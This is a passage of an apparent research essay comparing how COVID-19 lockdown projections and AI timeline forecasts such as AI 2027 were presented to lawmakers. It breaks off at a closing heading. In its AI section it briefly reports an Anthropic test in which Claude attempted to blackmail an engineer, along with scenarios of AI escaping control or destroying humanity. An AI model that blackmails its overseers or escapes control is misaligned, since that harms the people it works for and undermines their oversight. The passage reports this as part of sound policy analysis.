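The paper calls the simulation "illustrative only" and says that R would have fallen even without government action, which makes the estimate too high. It also notes that overwhelmed hospitals would have pushed deaths up.

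The number was sometimes cited without those warnings. In Wighton's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Imperial's own announcement, Flaxman said it was "clear to us" that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state cited the paper in a court case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That is about 1% of Belgium's population, which makes sense only if nearly every Belgian would otherwise have caught the virus by early May.

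Most published challenges concern a different claim in the paper, that lockdown alone reduced R by 81%. Sweden never locked down, so the model let the effect of the last measure vary by country. Critics who reran the code found that, with this setup, the model estimated that a ban on public events cut R by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. They accepted that restrictions had slowed the virus, but argued that governments had introduced them too close together for anyone to tell which had worked.

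Wood and colleagues object that the model holds R constant during lockdown. They argue that R should fall sharply at first, as people confined to their homes run out of household members to infect, and then recover as a growing share of infections occurs among key workers. They replaced the fixed steps in R with a curve that could bend at any time. In their version, English infections were already falling when lockdown began.

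This affects how much of the credit lockdown deserves, but it makes little difference to the estimate of 3.1 million, which depends on how many people would have died if nobody had done anything.

### Government orders and voluntary caution

Wood and colleagues estimated when infections peaked by finding the smooth curve of daily infections that best explained each day's deaths, given how long the disease takes to kill. Their median delay from infection to death is 23 days, and the most common delay is about 19. English hospital deaths peaked around 8 April, so infections probably peaked between 16 and 20 March, a few days before lockdown.

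A large survey that asked English people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also supports that timing, and suggests a slightly earlier peak. Wood and colleagues found that only two lockdowns across ten countries, Belgium's first and Italy's second, coincided with the turning point in infections. They also found that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster.

If infections peaked before the lockdown on 23 March, Ferguson's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have halved British deaths is too high, because it assumes that infections were still doubling every few days. Britons could still have been responding to government instructions, since the government had asked them on 16 March to keep their distance, and schools closed later that week.

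American data separate the effects of stay-at-home orders from those of voluntary caution more clearly. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson 2020) used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses to compare places in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county line, where only one side was under a stay-at-home order. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. Visits began to drop before the orders came and fell further where more people had died.

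This is strong evidence against the assumption of unchanged behaviour, but it doesn't show that government action was unimportant. Shop visits are only one kind of contact, and people who stayed away without a local order had still heard the president's guidelines and seen schools close. Some may have stayed at home because of the projections.

*A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality* (Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, 2022) concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2% on average. A later version raised the estimate to about 3%.

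Bhatt and Flaxman, whose own estimate was much higher, were among the critics. Bhatt objected that the review counted any policy with at least one compulsory measure as a lockdown, and Flaxman that it excluded studies based on how diseases spread. Herby and colleagues compared compulsory measures with a policy of recommendations, so their estimate, even if right, doesn't measure how many lives recommendations and fear had already saved. Flaxman and colleagues compared everything that happened with no response at all. Both estimates could be roughly right if most of the reduction in contacts would have happened without compulsion.

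In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published an evidence review, *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*. It found clear evidence that strict packages of measures had reduced transmission, with the strongest effects from distancing and lockdowns. It did not assess their social and economic harms. Most of the studies were observational, and it is easier to show that a measure slowed the virus than to estimate how many deaths it prevented.

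Later studies have tried to get around these problems, which are worst for the first wave. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, point out that governments acted at such similar times that their policies are hard to compare. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*, note that people can change their behaviour without being ordered to, and that there is no definitive way to measure each policy's effect on deaths. Any precise estimate of the lives saved by lockdown in spring 2020 is therefore doubtful, whether it is in the thousands or the millions.

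### How much depends on unchanged behaviour

Caution would have lowered the no-response totals mainly by reducing the share of people infected. The table below uses the simple final-size formula with an R0 of 2.4, scaled so that the first row matches Imperial's totals. It assumes people cut their contacts by the same amount throughout the epidemic.

| Lasting cut in contacts | Share infected | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
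|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20% | 77% | 450,000 | 1.9 million |
| 40% | 54% | 310,000 | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 31% | 180,000 | 0.8 million |
| 60% | No large epidemic | – | – |

Mild caution that cut contacts by a fifth would prevent only about an eighth of the deaths, while halving contacts would prevent nearly two thirds. With an R0 of 3, halving contacts would still leave about 340,000 deaths in Britain.

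People tend to be most careful when deaths are rising and to relax when deaths fall. Without a vaccine, caution that eventually wears off can delay infections but cannot end the epidemic before enough people are immune to stop it from growing. The share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R0, or 58% at an R0 of 2.4. At best, temporary caution would have reduced deaths to about 340,000 in Great Britain and 1.5 million in the United States.

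Without a vaccine, the assumption that behaviour would not change accounts for up to a third of the projected 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths. Variation between people could lower the remainder considerably, while overwhelmed hospitals would have raised it. If people had stayed careful until a vaccine arrived, the assumption could account for most of both totals.

Ferguson and colleagues expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months, and nobody knew how long people would stay careful without orders. Given what they knew in March 2020, an unrestricted epidemic could still have killed hundreds of thousands of people in Britain and more than a million in the United States. But the exact figures assumed that neither the government nor the public would react. Wood and colleagues subtract recorded deaths from the projected half a million and get about 300,000 British lives saved, which they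 rightly treat as an upper bound.

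## Whether the figures were misread or badly presented

The remaining judgement is that the models were adequate but the communication failed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, came close to this view when he told the UK's public inquiry that scenario models were "not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023*, 2023).

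If Whitty is right, the audience is mostly at fault. But Imperial and IHME had both used the language of prediction, and the White House had presented its range on 31 March without making clear what condition it assumed. Whitty was talking about the models that SAGE used, and the evidence on those is mixed too.

### What ministers asked for and what they understood

Part of the trouble began with what officials asked modellers to do. According to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of the British government's 2023 technical report, officials' early requests to the modelling group SPI-M-O focused on "predicting the future" rather than on general insights from modelling. Policymakers also took comfort from a line on a graph that seemed to show what a policy would do.

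Requests to the modellers improved once a team at the centre of government coordinated them and an official who understood academic modelling co-chaired the subgroup. By spring 2021, when ministers were planning the way out of lockdown, the modellers' main advice was to lift restrictions when the data allowed instead of on fixed dates, and this was useful whichever course the epidemic took.

The Inquiry was blunter in its report on political decision-making, published on 20 November 2025. It found that "Ministers failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling" (quoted in Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News). Responding in March 2026, the UK government acknowledged that the report had exposed a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy.

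In his written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Patrick Vallance said that decision-makers usually understood SAGE's advice and its uncertainties, though he often had to explain concepts many times. But in notes he kept during the pandemic, which the Inquiry's counsel read out, he wrote that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was "clearly bamboozled" at a meeting about schools in May 2020. Vallance also wrote that Johnson "struggled with whole concept of doubling" times and, one day that September, reacted with alarm to graphs he had seen six hours earlier.

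Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual. He recalled a call with science advisers from across Europe in which one said their country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves, and everyone burst out laughing because it was true in every country.

These notes are weaker evidence for the Inquiry's finding than they seem. They show a prime minister having trouble with graphs, relative risk and exponential growth. That is a different problem from mistaking the conditional figure of 510,000 deaths for a prediction, and a person can have either problem without the other.

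At least one of Johnson's apparent confusions was also a fair question. In September 2020 he asked whether the whole thing was "a mirage" and the curves followed a natural pattern whatever the government did. Vallance noted "incredulity in the room", but told the Inquiry that waves do come down eventually as behaviour and immunity change, although he was sure that restrictions had brought these ones down. In 2024, Wood and colleagues were still disputing how much of the first decline was due to lockdown.

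SAGE passed on its advice in a way that made uncertainty easy to lose. Its minutes gave the central view, and Whitty and Vallance described the range of opinion to Johnson in person, mostly without a written record. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness. But he thought it helped to have two scientists in the room who could correct each other, and that longer minutes would have gone unread. With hindsight, he saw a case for issuing short minutes straight away and fuller ones later.

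openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* reports that Graham Medley, an epidemic modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the government had also withheld key policy information from modellers. Whitty said that SAGE needed to know the government's strategic aim before it could advise on how to achieve it, but the government was sometimes waiting for SAGE to provide that aim. Modellers who don't know which policies ministers are considering have to guess which conditions to model, and if they model the wrong policy, explaining the projection carefully won't make it useful.

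### The slide showing 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England, and Vallance presented charts to explain why. One showed several academic groups' winter scenarios for daily deaths in England. The highest curve peaked at about 4,000.

A slide in the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) is a good test of whether clear labels prevent misreading. Its heading stated the condition, "if no changes in policy or behaviour", and text in capitals underneath described the curves as scenarios, "NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". The March documents had rarely been so explicit.

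The label did not work well. Three days later, Graham Stringer told Vallance at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the graph had "frightened a lot of people", according to Research Professional News' *MPs question the chief scientific and medical advisers*. Vallance said that the aim was not to frighten people and that the figures were a scenario. The New European reported his answer in a story that still referred to "the models predicting 4,000 deaths a day".

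Vallance may have blurred the distinction between a scenario and a forecast himself. According to the same story, he said that earlier scenarios had turned out to be right. That is an odd defence of a scenario, because it invites people to judge the new one as a forecast.

Greg Clark began by asking how many deaths a day Vallance expected at the winter peak without the new measures. He wanted a single number, as he had in March. Vallance directed him to a different chart, which combined all the groups' models to project the next six weeks. Vallance told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that, if nothing changed, hospital admissions would pass their first-wave level towards the end of November, and deaths might reach their first-wave level in mid-December.

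He then explained that the groups had drawn up the scenarios a couple of weeks earlier to help revise the government's reasonable worst case. They had assumed R would be between 1.3 and 1.5 and might rise by 10% in winter. The groups had no consensus on anything beyond six weeks.

The slide labelled the work "early" and dated it to the week of 9 October, but did not give the assumed R. This was a serious omission because small differences in R have large effects over a winter. With an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, as in *Report 9*, infections double about every 17 days at an R of 1.3 and every nine days at an R of 1.65, which is 10% above 1.5. Over eight weeks, they would grow about 10-fold at the lower R and 75-fold at the higher one, ignoring any slowdown from immunity. The groups could therefore follow the same instructions and get very different peaks.

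The condition on the slide was also out of date. The groups had started work on the scenarios before 14 October, when a new system of local restrictions, known as tiers, took effect in most of England. Clark spent much of the hearing asking whether the newer six-week projections accounted for the tiers. Vallance said they did, to the extent that the tiers' effects already showed in the data. But because people are admitted to hospital some time after infection, hospital data could not yet show the full effect.

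Clark pointed out that positive tests in Liverpool had fallen from about 3,500 a day to 1,900. Whitty replied that the fall was mainly among younger adults, while infections were still rising in the age groups most likely to need hospital care. A few days later the Office for National Statistics estimated that new infections in England were 45,700 a day in the week to 31 October, down from 51,900 the week before, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. Infections may therefore have stopped growing before the lockdown began on 5 November, although Whitty's point about age means hospitals could still have struggled.

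The case for acting did not depend on the 4,000 figure. Whitty told the MPs that his advice rested mostly on what had already happened. English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and over 10,000 on the day of the hearing. The last two figures imply that the number doubled roughly every 17 days. At that pace, there would be 20,000 patients by 20 November and 40,000 by early December. This is also a projection, but it assumes only that growth continues at the same pace, and anyone can check the starting figure and the arithmetic.

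Whitty later told the Inquiry that he preferred this kind of evidence because people can argue with a model but not with the number of patients in hospital. One camp said the modelling exaggerated everything, while an opposing camp used it to ask why the government wasn't doing more. He thought many people in both camps would have used a model to support their position almost whatever it showed. Better labels would not have changed their minds, but their willingness to use models this way is a good reason not to give them a chart that only specialists can interpret.

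### The correction and the regulator

The government soon had to reissue some of the charts, though not the one with the 4,000 peak. The error was in the ranges on the six-week projections, which Vallance had called more reliable. City AM reported that the correction lowered the top of the range for daily deaths from 1,500 to just under 1,000. On 9 November Lord Lilley asked ministers in the House of Lords about the reissued charts and the decisions based on them (Hansard, 2020). The mistake was in the published numbers, not in how people read them, and those numbers were in circulation when MPs debated the lockdown.

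Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, had already written to Vallance on 5 November. He said the government had not always published supporting information in time, which could confuse the public and undermine confidence. Humpherson (2020) wanted officials who refer to models in public, particularly to inform major decisions, to publish the results, methods and main assumptions at the same time. In *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*, Osborne (2020) reported the letter as criticism of the 4,000 projection, whose data and assumptions the government had not released.

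According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, hospital capacity was one of the main reasons for the new restrictions, but England also did not routinely publish the capacity figures. Clark had asked two days earlier for the model behind the NHS's capacity chart. In *Response from Sir Patrick Vallance to Ed Humpherson*, Vallance agreed with him that timely publication was very important.

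The government's technical report gives a different explanation of what went wrong. According to *Chapter 5*, the press and social media "invariably focus on the most extreme results", and in autumn 2020 many outlets picked the most pessimistic of four groups' scenarios. The passage describes the coverage fairly but omits that the government had shown those scenarios at a televised press conference on the day it announced a lockdown. A chart shown in that setting looks like the reason for the decision, regardless of any caveats printed with it.

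Vallance told MPs it was regrettable if the nuances had not come across. Whitty told the Inquiry that he and Vallance were uncomfortable about explaining models in short briefings. Since they knew the risk, the presenters deserve at least as much blame as the reporters. The modellers deserve less, because they had prepared rough work for planners and labelled it as such.

### Experiments on trust in models

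Presenters often leave out uncertainty because they fear that it will reduce public support. Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested whether it does in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. They varied how politicians and the media talked about COVID-19 models and their uncertainty, and measured the effect on trust in science and support for policies based on it.

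Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, so the fear of doing so has some basis. Playing uncertainty down raised support in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could undo some of that gain or even reduce trust in science. Criticism of the models by Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism by Republicans. Perhaps people expected Republicans to attack the models and gave more weight to criticism from Democrats. If so, Rand Paul's attack in the Senate may have changed few minds.

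Kreps concluded that politicians and the media could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. That is more optimistic than the finding about some contexts, and the difference may depend on whether a speaker describes the uncertainty or dwells on it. *Engaging with Uncertainty*, a policy brief (Halvey, 2020), summarises earlier studies with similar results. In these studies, reporting uncertainty in enough detail did not further reduce acceptance of a scientific message, even on politicised subjects. Giving only a worst case made people distrust the data and did little to make them act.

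The finding about reversals matters most for IHME, which changed its American total every few days. A forecaster who gives a single confident number gains some support that day but risks losing it at the next update. The reversal that damaged Imperial, from "500,000 to 20,000", was reported but had not happened. Stating the policy behind each number might have prevented that mistake, but a wider range around either number would not have.

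Surveys like these measure what people say soon after reading a short text. Kreps and Kriner studied trust, not whether people remember the condition attached to a number, and someone can trust a projection and still misunderstand it. The respondents were also members of the public, whereas a legislator can ask questions and call the modeller back.

### The Inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

Ministers and reporters in 2020 had only hours or days to absorb a projection, which might excuse their mistakes. The Inquiry's report criticised ministers for misunderstanding models, but its executive summary contains a similar mistake, even though the Inquiry had years to study the projections.

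According to the summary, modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and from an academic paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the estimated deaths from the actual number.

The main report was more cautious, saying that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. When it came out, Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, said "the evidence suggests" that deaths would have been 48% lower, as quoted in Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’*. Five days later, *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), an article on the website of the barristers' group Garden Court North Chambers, stated the estimate as fact, saying that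 mistakes and delays had "led to approximately 23,000 avoidable deaths".

On 19 February 2026 Humpherson wrote to the Inquiry. His office, the Office for Statistics Regulation, had no formal authority over the Inquiry's report, so he was only offering advice, and he stressed that he was not questioning the report's conclusions about the timing of lockdown. The office found two faults in the summary. The words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was. The summary also described the wrong condition, because it mentioned only the lockdown of 23 March, while Ferguson had confirmed that the model brought forward by a week both that lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March.

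In the modelled scenario, the government asks people to keep their distance on 9 March and locks the country down on 16 March, but the summary describes a scenario with no measures before the lockdown.

Suppose, for illustration, that infections doubled every four days before the voluntary measures and every 14 days between those measures and lockdown, then fell. Taking both steps a week earlier removes a week of fast growth, so infections peak at about 30% of the level they would otherwise have reached. Moving only the lockdown a week earlier removes a week of slow growth, so they peak at about 70%. Imperial's model gave a 48% reduction in deaths for moving both steps. Its figure for moving the lockdown alone would have been smaller, and smaller still if infections had already peaked before 23 March, as Wood and colleagues estimate.

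The condition also affects how much blame ministers deserve. Vallance told the Inquiry that the weekend of 14 and 15 March, or perhaps a few days before, was probably the earliest the government could have decided on the full set of measures. The voluntary measures in the model begin on 9 March, which is as early as he thought possible, or earlier. Avoiding some of the 23,000 deaths would therefore have required a decision that he doubted anyone could have made in time.

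Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). He accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and that the summary had not expressed the uncertainty well enough. He said the Inquiry, which had eight more reports due, had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter beside the report.

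He did not withdraw the figure or change the Inquiry's finding that the country should have locked down a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence. That is reasonable, since Vallance and others had also told the Inquiry that lockdown came too late. Connah also wrote that the academic paper had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position".

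The complaint about the paper is fair. Humpherson had also acknowledged that Knock and colleagues did not spell out their counterfactual, so the modellers share responsibility for this mistake. But Connah's conclusion does not follow. Readers can learn from general warnings about uncertainty that the answer might be higher or lower than 23,000, but not that the model was used to answer a different question.

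Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics critical of the Inquiry, pointed out that it had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and then presented a scenario as a fact itself. Johnston reported their further objections. They were right that the figure combined the effects of legal restrictions and voluntary changes in behaviour. They also said that the modelling had not appeared as a peer-reviewed study, but Science Translational Medicine had published the paper by Knock and colleagues in 2021.

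Replacing "established" with "estimated" would correct only the first of the two faults Humpherson identified. To correct the second, the summary would have to say that the 23,000 figure assumes voluntary measures from 9 March.

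## What the episode implies for presenting AI scenarios to lawmakers

AI forecasters also present conditional figures to politicians. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), their best-known work, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In one ending, developers keep racing and the AI destroys humanity, while in the other, more hopeful one, they slow down.

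### A forecast in the form of a story

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. He and his co-authors described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and the story as their best guess, but they also wrote that it showed only one of many possible futures. Readers could therefore reasonably treat it as either a forecast or a scenario.

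Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a story contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely.

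The probabilities are in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median | 80% interval |
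|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, earlier than any of these medians. According to Lifland, its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. The group still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it.

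The most likely year for an event (the mode) can be well before the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The forecast also implies an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

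Press coverage lost that distinction. In May 2025 The New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Vice President JD Vance also read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though that alone doesn't show whether he took 2027 as the expected date. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note to its introduction explaining that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Before then, readers had to look outside the introduction for this information.

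### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first four rows below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

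| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months sooner | About 18 months sooner |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner, under a similar headline, wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

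The AI Futures Project objected that several articles had compared its old mode, the single most likely year, with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 instead of the old median of 2028 made the shift look a year longer. The group admitted that it had not published its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In March 2020, reporters had mistaken projections under two different conditions for a revised estimate. The AI forecast really had been revised, but the articles overstated the change.

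Some of the change came from corrections to the forecasters' own work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Lifland and Jurkovic also found a bug in one of the original models that had made its median about nine months too early. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded instead that AI progress had slowed.

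After lengthening its forecasts, the AI Futures Project shortened them in April 2026 because AI had improved at coding faster than it expected. It reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put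 the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This suggests the model was overconfident, although METR's estimate is also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland's original interval for the superhuman coder, from 2026 to after 2050, is consistent with every revision so far, but it is so wide that it would have been consistent with almost anything. Ferguson's early range for deaths from variant CJD had the same problem.

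### AI scenarios in Congress

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from the film *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army". "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress," he said (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He made it clear that this was a bad case by calling it a nightmare, but he didn't say how likely it was or when it might happen.

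The witnesses were more careful. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how AI would develop and how people would adopt it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" could destroy electric grids and empty every bank account in the world. He gave no probability for this and said nobody knew when such systems might arrive. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of AI escaping control or becoming a weapon. This proposal was probably the more useful part of his evidence, because the programme would give members some of the numbers his scenario lacked.

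*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, reports that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Anthropic had observed this behaviour, so it was neither a projection nor fiction. But Anthropic's researchers had designed the situation, and members would need to know how closely it resembled ordinary use before drawing conclusions about such use.

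At a gathering of lawmakers in 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether anyone believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to the Office of Rep. Min, the experts stressed AI's growing capabilities and urged lawmakers to be thoughtful and well informed. Like Greg Clark when he asked about the epidemic in March 2020, Crane did not specify a policy or a period, so an honest expert would have had to supply both before answering.

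The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, says that today's AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Researchers can test that claim on existing models, but it leaves open what later systems might do.

Axios also listed individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20% but said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The list does not attach a date or a policy to any estimate. Some of the spread must reflect disagreement about the technology, but some could reflect different guesses about what governments will do.

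### A six-week delay

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by 30 November 2026 Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

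The next day, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the AI Futures Project's model slightly underestimated the effect. In the same passage, he specified that the estimate applies if the company delays one pretraining run but does not stop its research.

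Lifland also estimated the effect of making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how long this wait would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
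|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland sets conditions for the longer wait that he calls generous. The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He says both his figures are medians of wide distributions.

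These estimates are more useful to a legislator than a predicted year for superintelligence. Each one compares the model's results with and without a policy, so some errors cancel out. If the model puts superintelligence a year too early in both cases, the difference between them may still be about right. But an error about how much AI research depends on having the newest system won't cancel out, because that dependence determines the difference. The two sets of estimates aren't independent evidence on that point, since they come from the same model.

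Lifland and Amodei can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei was comparing the delay with his company's lead over its rivals, and Lifland was estimating its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The stated purpose of the delay was to make the next model safer through extra security work, and neither number measures how much safer that work makes it.

A summary can omit the condition attached to even a carefully worded estimate. "Six-week AI pause gains two days" would be a fair summary of Lifland's number, but readers might conclude that stopping AI research achieves nothing. Lifland disagrees and wants companies to pause research as soon as possible.

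### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

Epidemic modellers agreed on how a virus spreads, so their models produced similar projections for an epidemic with no response, but AI forecasters do not agree on a comparable mechanism for how AI develops.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions a central step in the AI Futures Project's argument, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. The group treats this step as one more research milestone. Sceptics reply that it may depend on things that research inside an AI company can't speed up, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli is undecided on that, but points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they give people who already doubted the later step no reason to change their minds.

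AI forecasters also have few outcomes to learn from. Epidemic modellers could soon test their methods against places where deaths had already peaked, and later against new waves. Nobody has observed the arrival of superintelligence, so AI forecasters can test themselves only on earlier steps, and a good record on those may not carry over to forecasts of superintelligence.

Even these earlier steps are hard to measure. People disputed which deaths to count as COVID-19 deaths, but the projections and the counts were both numbers of deaths. Many AI forecasts have instead relied on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

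Different measures can also give opposite impressions of whether progress is ahead of a scenario or behind it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

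The people with the most information about AI often have a financial interest, whereas Ferguson's team did not sell a product whose value depended on the government's decision. One of the three witnesses at the June 2025 hearing was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to "get safety right" (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). The witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 included an executive from Google and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

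It is hard to say which way this interest pushes the forecasts, because a company might play down risks to avoid regulation or exaggerate the power of its products to impress investors. But ignoring developers would have been a mistake recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that professional forecasters and AI experts had mostly underestimated progress, whereas company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. Committees should hear from developers alongside witnesses who have independent access to the same data.

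These differences are reasons to trust AI forecasts less than epidemic projections, but careful presentation is at least as important for AI forecasts. A legislator could check Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths with a short calculation, but can't check a predicted date for superintelligence that way, and so depends more on what the forecaster says about it.

### Five rules for presenting a scenario

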